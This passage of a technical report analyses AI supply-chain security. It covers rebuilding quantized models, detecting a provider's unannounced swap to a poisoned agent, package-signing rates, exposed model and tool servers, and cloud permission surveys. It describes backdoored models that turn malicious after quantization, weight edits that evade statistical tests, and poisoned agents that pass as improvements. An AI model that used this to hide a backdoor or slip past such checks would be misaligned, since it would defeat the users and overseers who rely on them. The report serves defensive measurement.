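Turning off the combined step made results identical across the tested processors for the main quantization types, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model tested. As of September 2026, llama.cpp left the step on by default.

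An approximate match is much weaker evidence than an exact one. In one model with 1.1 billion quantized weights, an attacker could have made about two million small changes at random positions without exceeding the differences between untampered rebuilds. Carefully chosen changes were even harder to detect. All three statistical tests missed a change to a few numbers that made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". If the rebuild had been exact, comparing its digest with the model's would have revealed even a single altered number.

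An exact rebuild shows only that nobody tampered with the weights during conversion. If the lab's own weights contain a backdoor, the rebuild reproduces it. In earlier work, researchers built models that seem harmless at full precision but turn malicious after quantization. A company that plans to run a quantized copy should therefore run its safety tests on that copy, not on the original.

### Models behind a provider's interface

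A company that calls a lab's hosted model sees only the model's replies and has no file to hash, so it has to look for unannounced changes in how the model behaves. One method is to score the model on a fixed set of questions and repeat the test later. Random variation can cause a false alarm or hide a real change.

The experiment by Hu and colleagues gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose a provider replaced their clean 4-billion-parameter agent with a poisoned one. On a test of shell commands, the clean agent got the first word of the command right 64.6 percent of the time and the poisoned agents 67.2 percent. The number of independent questions needed for each version is roughly:

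n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The constants allow a false alarm in 5 percent of tests and a missed change in 20 percent. This gives about 5,200 questions. On general benchmarks, where the scores before agent training were 58.3 and 58.5 percent, it gives about 950,000. These are calculated error rates, and a real test would also have to deal with related questions and ordinary updates to the model.

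The poisoned models scored slightly higher on both measures, so a customer who noticed the difference might take it for an improvement. Comparing the wording of replies might require fewer questions to reveal a change, but it could also raise a false alarm when the provider makes a harmless change, such as moving the model to different hardware. Neither method would expose the backdoor itself unless a question happened to contain the trigger.

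Only the provider could supply stronger evidence. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* points to research on cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular reply, and on replaying a model's calculations exactly. If the provider first published a digest of its model, such a proof could reveal an unannounced replacement without giving customers the weights, but it wouldn't show whether the original model was safe.

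## Measurements and surveys: how common the weaknesses are

Incidents and experiments show what attackers can do but not how many companies are exposed, because most unsigned releases and carelessly configured roles are never publicly reported. Researchers and security companies have tried to measure this by counting signatures in registries, scanning the internet for open servers, inspecting cloud accounts and surveying security staff. Their percentages may be of files, packages, roles or whole companies, and the same weakness can look more than twice as common when the denominator changes.

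### Signed packages

PyPI (2025) reports that 17 percent of uploads in 2025 included an attestation. Developers published about 3.9 million new files that year, so roughly 660,000 would have had one. They uploaded more than 20 percent of files through trusted publishing, which over 50,000 projects now use.

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) sampled packages from five registries and collected their releases from April 2024 to September 2026. Of the 168 PyPI packages in three of the samples, 40 percent had an attestation on at least one release, as did 43 percent of the 166 npm packages.

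A package counts towards these figures if even one of its releases has an attestation, which partly explains the gap between 40 percent and PyPI's 17 percent. The samples excluded packages with fewer than four releases in the period. In one sample, only 13.7 percent of the randomly drawn packages had enough releases to qualify, so the figures cover active projects and probably overstate the share of packages with attestations across a whole registry.

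On npm, 51.4 percent of the popular packages had provenance, compared with 25.9 percent of the randomly drawn ones. A company that refused every package without provenance would exclude about half of the popular packages and three quarters of the randomly drawn ones. Few companies could run an agent under that rule, so most will have to require attestations project by project.

Registries can get more packages signed by making signatures compulsory. Maven Central, the main registry for Java, requires a PGP signature on every file, and 99 percent of its sampled packages had one. RubyGems doesn't require signatures, and 5.9 percent of its sampled releases had a Sigstore-style signature. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared Maven, PyPI, the container registry DockerHub and Hugging Face, and found that requiring signatures increases their number, while dedicated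 tools improve their quality. It also found that maintainers who start signing tend to continue. Santos-Grueiro's data mostly show the same pattern, although 19 of 188 packages that had published attested stable releases later published one without an attestation.

| Source | Unit counted | Period | Share with a signature or attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | Uploads | 2025 | 17% |
| Santos-Grueiro, PyPI | Active packages, any release | April 2024 to September 2026 | 40% |
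| Santos-Grueiro, npm | Active packages, any release | April 2024 to September 2026 | 43% |
| Santos-Grueiro, Maven Central | Active packages, any release | April 2024 to September 2026 | 99% (PGP) |
| Santos-Grueiro, RubyGems | Releases of active packages | April 2024 to September 2026 | 5.9% |

### How often a missing attestation could reveal an attack

Like PyPI's warnings, any check for a missing attestation relies on the project's earlier releases. Santos-Grueiro examined all 1,654 established npm packages that security advisories listed as attacked between April 2023 and September 2026, and found that 289 (17.5 percent) had published provenance or used trusted publishing before the attack.

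The 17.5 percent is uncertain because worms hit many packages at once, and two campaigns account for about half of the 289. Allowing for this clustering gives a range of 6.5 to 43.9 percent. Attackers also published 119 malicious versions through the projects' own trusted publishers, as in the TanStack attack. A check for missing evidence would have passed all 119.

The JavaScript package manager pnpm has an optional setting that refuses a release if an earlier release of the same package had stronger evidence. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases in total. The setting would have flagged 17 of these releases, but the attackers could have avoided detection for 15 of those by adding evidence of their own. For most of the 15, provenance from a repository that the attacker controlled would have been enough, because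 pnpm checks only whether provenance exists. A check for the right signer, the condition s ∈ T in the acceptance rule, would have rejected that provenance.

The setting also blocks genuine releases. With it on, pnpm could not install the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages. Fourteen of the 16 failures came from one security fix for semver, a library for comparing version numbers. A maintainer had published the fix by hand in 2023, without provenance, so pnpm flagged it as a possible takeover. Among recently updated packages, 76 of 997 failed.

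LiteLLM shows how false alarms can hide a real attack. It had no attestations before the March attack. It adopted them afterwards, but then published dozens of genuine releases without them. A rule that compared October's malicious release with this history could have flagged it, but users would already have seen the same warning for many genuine releases.

A stricter rule would require each release to come from exactly the same signing identity. This rule caused an alert for 75.8 percent of packages with at least two Sigstore-signed releases, mostly because the certificate names the branch or tag and many projects sign each release from a new tag. Ignoring the branch and tag reduced this to 13.9 percent, but users would then miss an attack from a temporary branch, like the one on Red Hat's npm packages.

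The same data support waiting before installing a new version. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and a strict one-day delay would have kept out 36 of them. PyPI reports that it handled 66 percent of malware reports within four hours and 92 percent within a day. Those times are counted from when someone reports the malware, so the exposure can last longer.

### Why a signed commit is not a signed release

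Developers can also sign their commits. *Claimed or Attested?* (Mockus, 2026) scanned 5.87 billion commits in World of Code, a collection of public version histories, and found that 17.59 percent were signed.

Of the 62.6 million authors in the collection, 0.74 percent had signed with a personal key, and 50.3 percent had only signatures made by GitHub. GitHub automatically signs changes that people make on its website, using one key for everyone, and that key appears on commits by 30 million different authors. Its signature shows that a change went through GitHub. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account and edits a file on the website, GitHub signs that change too.

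Even a personal signature covers only the source code at one commit, not the package a pipeline later builds from it. Signing every commit would therefore not have protected LiteLLM's users in October, when the malicious files entered the package during the build.

Signed commits are still useful as evidence about the source. In the Trivy attack, for example, the forged commits were unsigned. A project could refuse to build from unsigned commits, but it would also have to decide whose keys to accept.

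### Signed models and the code that loads them

Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) examined the security of Hugging Face in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face*, when the site had about 60,000 models. By November 2026, Düzgün's scan covered 3.27 million. Jiang and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who used models from the site. The interviewees commonly chose models from well-known technology companies, partly because they trusted those companies to prepare the training data carefully. People who choose models this way need to know whether a model really comes from the company named on its page, which a signature can show.

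NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue, and OpenSSF describes a prototype at Google's Kaggle that automatically signs models as authors upload them. Neither project shows what share of models is signed on Hugging Face, where far more people publish. None of the 198 popular repositories of quantized models in the llama.cpp study contained enough information to rebuild a file exactly.

A signature is also useless if developers never check it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied how developers load models that a public scanner had flagged as dangerous. They started with 16,977 flagged Hugging Face models in January 2026 and searched GitHub for their names. They found 3,757 of the models, or 22.1 percent, mentioned in at least one public repository. The names appeared 21,313 times across 5,040 repositories.

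The researchers then analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 of these repositories, excluding test files. They traced how each program used the model's name and extracted the most frequent patterns. None of the patterns included a check of the model's origin. In some programs, the developer passed the name of a flagged model straight to the loading function and turned on "trust_remote_code" in the same line.

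This is the best available evidence that developers skip verification, but it has limits. The method finds common patterns, so it would miss a check that only a few projects perform. A company might also verify models in its deployment system, outside the Python code. People who use flagged models may be less careful than other developers.

The scanner flags files that could run code as well as files that do something harmful, so a flagged file isn't necessarily malicious. The most frequently mentioned model was one that Hugging Face uses for its own tests. The most frequently mentioned model outside testing appeared in 449 repositories. Developers had fine-tuned it into 24 further models, only four of which had switched to the safer safetensors format. A questionable file format can thus spread to new models without an attack.

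### Open model servers

Some companies leave their model servers open to strangers. Ollama, a popular program for serving models on one's own machines, has no built-in login. A normal installation accepts connections only from the same machine, but the standard Docker instructions make it reachable from other machines unless a firewall blocks it.

In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the whole IPv4 internet every day from February 2025 to February 2026 and counted the addresses that answered as an Ollama server would. The daily count rose from 10,473 on the first day to 16,059 on the last, with an average of 13,254. Over the year, they saw 152,137 different addresses.

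The yearly total is more than nine times the final day's count because addresses appeared and disappeared during the year. About a quarter of them appeared on only one day, and the median address appeared on five. The average works out at about 32 days because a minority stayed open for months. One machine can also use several addresses over a year, so the total isn't a count of servers.

Anyone who can reach an open Ollama server can normally download, create, copy and delete models on it. A stranger could therefore replace the model an agent uses with a different one under the same name, without stealing a credential or defeating a signature check. Xu and colleagues only asked each server for its version and its list of models, so they didn't measure how often such replacements happen or how many of the servers supported agents.

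Hosting and cloud companies operated the five networks with the most open servers. Few owners updated the software. For five known vulnerabilities, 0.43 to 2.90 percent of affected addresses moved to a fixed version while they remained visible. Providers could notify many of these owners at once or block Ollama's port by default.

Tool servers often lack access controls too. *Exposed by Design* (2026) searched the public internet for MCP servers and tested how they behaved. Of the servers it tested, 91.8 percent had no OAuth layer to control access. It also found 687 tools that let callers run shell commands without access controls. Between two scans about three days apart, 41.6 percent of the confirmed servers disappeared, which suggests that many were short-lived experiments.

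The 91.8 percent figure covers only servers that outsiders can reach. A company's internal servers may be better or worse protected. Some of the servers counted may also use a different kind of login, or offer public information that needs none. The 687 command-running tools are more alarming, because there is rarely a good reason to let strangers run commands.

### Agent configurations

*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) reports September 2026 scans of AI coding agents' configuration files in 3,171 public GitHub repositories. Of these, 2,660 were complete setups, combining parts such as skills, tool servers and permission settings, and 511 were collections of skills.

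| Weakness | Setups affected | Share of all 2,660 setups | Share of setups with the relevant part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP package without a fixed version | 260 | 9.8% | 24.5% of 1,063 with MCP configuration |
| Broad permission to run commands without asking | 67 | 2.5% | 12.6% of 533 with hooks or settings |
| Skill that grants itself broad use of tools | 101 | 3.8% | 5.1% of 1,988 with skills |

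The last column is more useful to a company that already uses the part in question. About one in four setups with MCP tools would fetch whatever version the registry offers at the time, as the invented shop does with its framework. A broad permission might, for example, let the agent run any Python program without asking the user. In total, 409 setups (15.4 percent) had at least one of the three weaknesses.

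These figures come from repositories that advertise their agent tools, so they may not represent private company setups. They also describe only what the files request. A sandbox or stricter company policy could make a broad permission harmless, and an unpinned package may keep running from a local copy for some time.

Kapner and colleagues also show how much a result can depend on the scanner's rules. Their scanner flagged 25.5 percent of setups with all 31 candidate rules, but 17.9 percent after they kept only the six most reliable rules and reviewed the results. They also had to withdraw 62 findings about the "find" command, which can start other programs. The scanner treated permission to use "find" as permission to run anything, but Claude Code still asks the user before "find" starts a program. A second program that the team wrote to check the scanner had the same error.

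Scans for malicious skills face a further problem, which Yang and colleagues make it possible to calculate. They tested one skill scanner with nine different language models on 5,520 cases drawn from skill marketplaces. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the scanner caught 96.4 percent of the harmful cases and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of the harmless ones. With GPT 5.5, it caught 99.0 percent and wrongly flagged 18.7 percent. The share of flagged skills that are actually harmful is:

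r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

where r is the share of harmful skills that the scanner catches, f is the share of harmless skills it wrongly flags, and b is the share of all skills that are harmful. The published scores imply that about 70 percent of the test cases were harmful, so most flagged cases really were harmful with either model. Suppose instead that 1 percent of the skills in a registry are harmful. With Gemini, the scanner would flag about 2 percent of the registry, and 45 percent of the flagged skills would be harmful. With GPT 5.5, it would flag almost 20 percent, and only 5 percent of those would be harmful. Someone who reported the flagged share as the malicious share would overstate the problem by a factor of two in one case and almost twenty in the other.

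### Permissions in cloud accounts

The security company Tenable publishes statistics from its product for inspecting cloud accounts. According to Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026), 18 percent of organisations had over-privileged roles that AWS's AI services could assume. That figure covers "critical or high" excessive permissions, according to Tenable's report page (2026), and 13 percent of organisations had them at the critical level. Tenable's press release (2026) dates the data to April to October 2025, with some AI findings up to December, but doesn't give the number of organisations.

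The 18 percent counts organisations with at least one such role, which makes large organisations look worse. Suppose that 1 percent of all AI roles are over-privileged and that they occur at random. An organisation with n roles then has at least one with probability:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This gives 5 percent for an organisation with five roles and 39 percent for one with 50, although both are equally careful with each role. The figure also depends on which organisations are counted in the total. If some of them don't use AWS's AI services, the rate among those that do must be higher. For example, it would be 36 percent if only half of the organisations in the total used these services.

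Tenable (2026) reports inactive roles as a percentage of roles, not of organisations. It found that 73 percent of roles for SageMaker, AWS's service for training and running models, were inactive, as were 70 percent of roles for agents on Bedrock, AWS's service for building on hosted models. In the full report, these figures refer to default execution roles, the standard roles under which the services run, so they don't show that 70 percent of all agents' roles are inactive.

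Deleting an inactive role takes little effort and removes permissions that an attacker could use. But the build role in the UNC6426 attack was in regular use, so a clean-up of inactive roles might not have affected it. Tenable also doesn't report how many of the inactive AI roles had excessive permissions.

Another widely quoted figure, 52 percent, is unclear because Tenable has described it in two ways. In its blog post, Tenable states that 52 percent of non-human identities have critical excessive permissions, but a Tenable manager told Information Security Buzz that 52 percent of organisations have such identities. An organisation with one such identity among a thousand would count fully towards the second figure but barely affect the first.

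Tenable also found that 13 percent of organisations had deployed packages with a known history of compromise, including some packages hit by the campaign that began with Nx. The figure doesn't measure how many organisations ran a malicious version, because a package keeps that history even after its maintainers release a clean version.

### What security staff report

Surveys can cover practices that scanners miss, but they depend on what respondents know and are willing to admit. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, surveyed 228 people, and 43 percent said their organisations used shared service accounts for agents. If the respondents were a random sample, the true figure would probably be between 37 and 49 percent. People who answer a security survey are unlikely to be a random sample, so the uncertainty is greater.

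Teleport, which sells software for controlling access to infrastructure, surveyed more than 200 security leaders in the United States. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* reports that 70 percent said their AI systems had more access than a person in the same role would get. Thirty-five percent had confirmed at least one AI-related incident, and another 24 percent suspected one.

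Organisations with over-privileged AI had an incident rate of 76 percent, about 4.5 times the 17 percent rate among those with least-privilege controls. Teleport called access the "single most predictive factor", ahead of industry, maturity and respondents' confidence. The difference was smaller for reliance on passwords and other long-lived credentials, with incident rates of 67 percent for high reliance and 47 percent for low.

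The two headline rates probably include suspected incidents. If the over-privileged group is the 70 percent with more access than a person, and everyone else is in the least-privilege group, the overall rate is:

0.70 × 76% + 0.30 × 17% ≈ 58%

The headline figure is close to the 59 percent who confirmed or suspected an incident, and far above the 35 percent who confirmed one. If it includes suspected incidents, about four in ten of the incidents it counts are unconfirmed.

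### Why a ratio of 4.5 does not show cause

With 200 respondents divided in the same way, the rounded numbers would be:

| | Incident | No incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-privileged AI | 106 | 34 | 140 |
| Least privilege | 10 | 50 | 60 |

Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. For a random sample with these numbers, the 95 percent range for the ratio is about 2.5 to 8. The bigger problem is that each respondent reported both the permissions and the incidents at the same time.

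An incident can change what people know about their permissions. After a break-in, investigators look at which roles the attacker used and often discover that they were too broad. A company without an incident may never look, and may believe that it follows least privilege. In the table, 106 of the 116 respondents with an incident (91 percent) reported over-privileged AI, compared with 34 of the 84 without one (40 percent). Suppose every company had the same excessive permissions, but 91 percent noticed after an incident and 40 percent otherwise. The survey would then give the same ratio, even though permissions had no effect on incidents.

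Differences in detection could make the survey understate or overstate the gap. Companies that restrict access carefully probably also keep better logs and notice more incidents, which would make the real gap wider than the survey shows. But respondents who worry about broad permissions may be quicker to suspect an incident, and the survey seems to include suspected incidents.

The two groups may also differ in other ways. A company with 50 agents has more roles to get wrong and more chances for something to fail than a company with one chatbot. But for the extent of AI use to explain the whole gap without any effect from access, heavy use would have to be at least 4.5 times as common among the over-privileged companies as among the others. Several smaller differences could together produce part of the gap. Ranking access above industry or maturity as a predictor doesn't rule this out unless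 the analysis also compares companies that are alike in those respects.

Teleport's question about access has a weakness too. An agent may need more access than a person in the same role, for instance if it deploys software for several teams. A person's permissions are also a poor standard for least privilege because they are often too broad.

Teleport also sells the controls that the survey favours, so it has a commercial interest in the results. The numbers may still be accurate, but the company chose the questions, the groups to compare and the headline result.

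The claim that excessive access makes incidents worse is still plausible, because the attacks on Nx's users and the European Commission show step by step how it happens. A survey like this can't measure how much worse. A better study would measure permissions directly from cloud accounts, then count confirmed incidents over the following year. A large company could get stronger evidence by narrowing its teams' roles in random order and comparing teams whose roles had been narrowed with those still waiting.

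### What telemetry finds and what respondents believe

Seventy percent of Teleport's respondents said their AI had more access than a person would, while Tenable, using telemetry, found seriously over-privileged AI roles in 18 percent of organisations. These figures are compatible because Tenable counted only severe cases in one provider's AI services, whereas Teleport's respondents could count any extra access, however small, in any AI system they run.

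Survey respondents may underestimate how much AI their organisations run. In a survey by Tenable and the Cloud Security Alliance, 55 percent of organisations said they used AI tools for active business needs. Tenable's telemetry found at least one AI or MCP package in the cloud environments of 70 percent of organisations. The samples differ, and a package may sit unused, but part of the gap could be software that security teams don't know about. If that software includes agents, the teams can't restrict those agents' roles.

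Respondents can also easily overlook inactive roles, which cause no errors and don't appear in activity logs. A security leader thinking of the agents in daily use could sincerely report least privilege while dozens of forgotten roles remain open. An inventory of the account would reveal them.

None of these comparisons checks a company's survey answers against its own cloud accounts. A company can do this itself by asking each team which permissions its agents have, then using the provider's policies to work out everything each agent can access.
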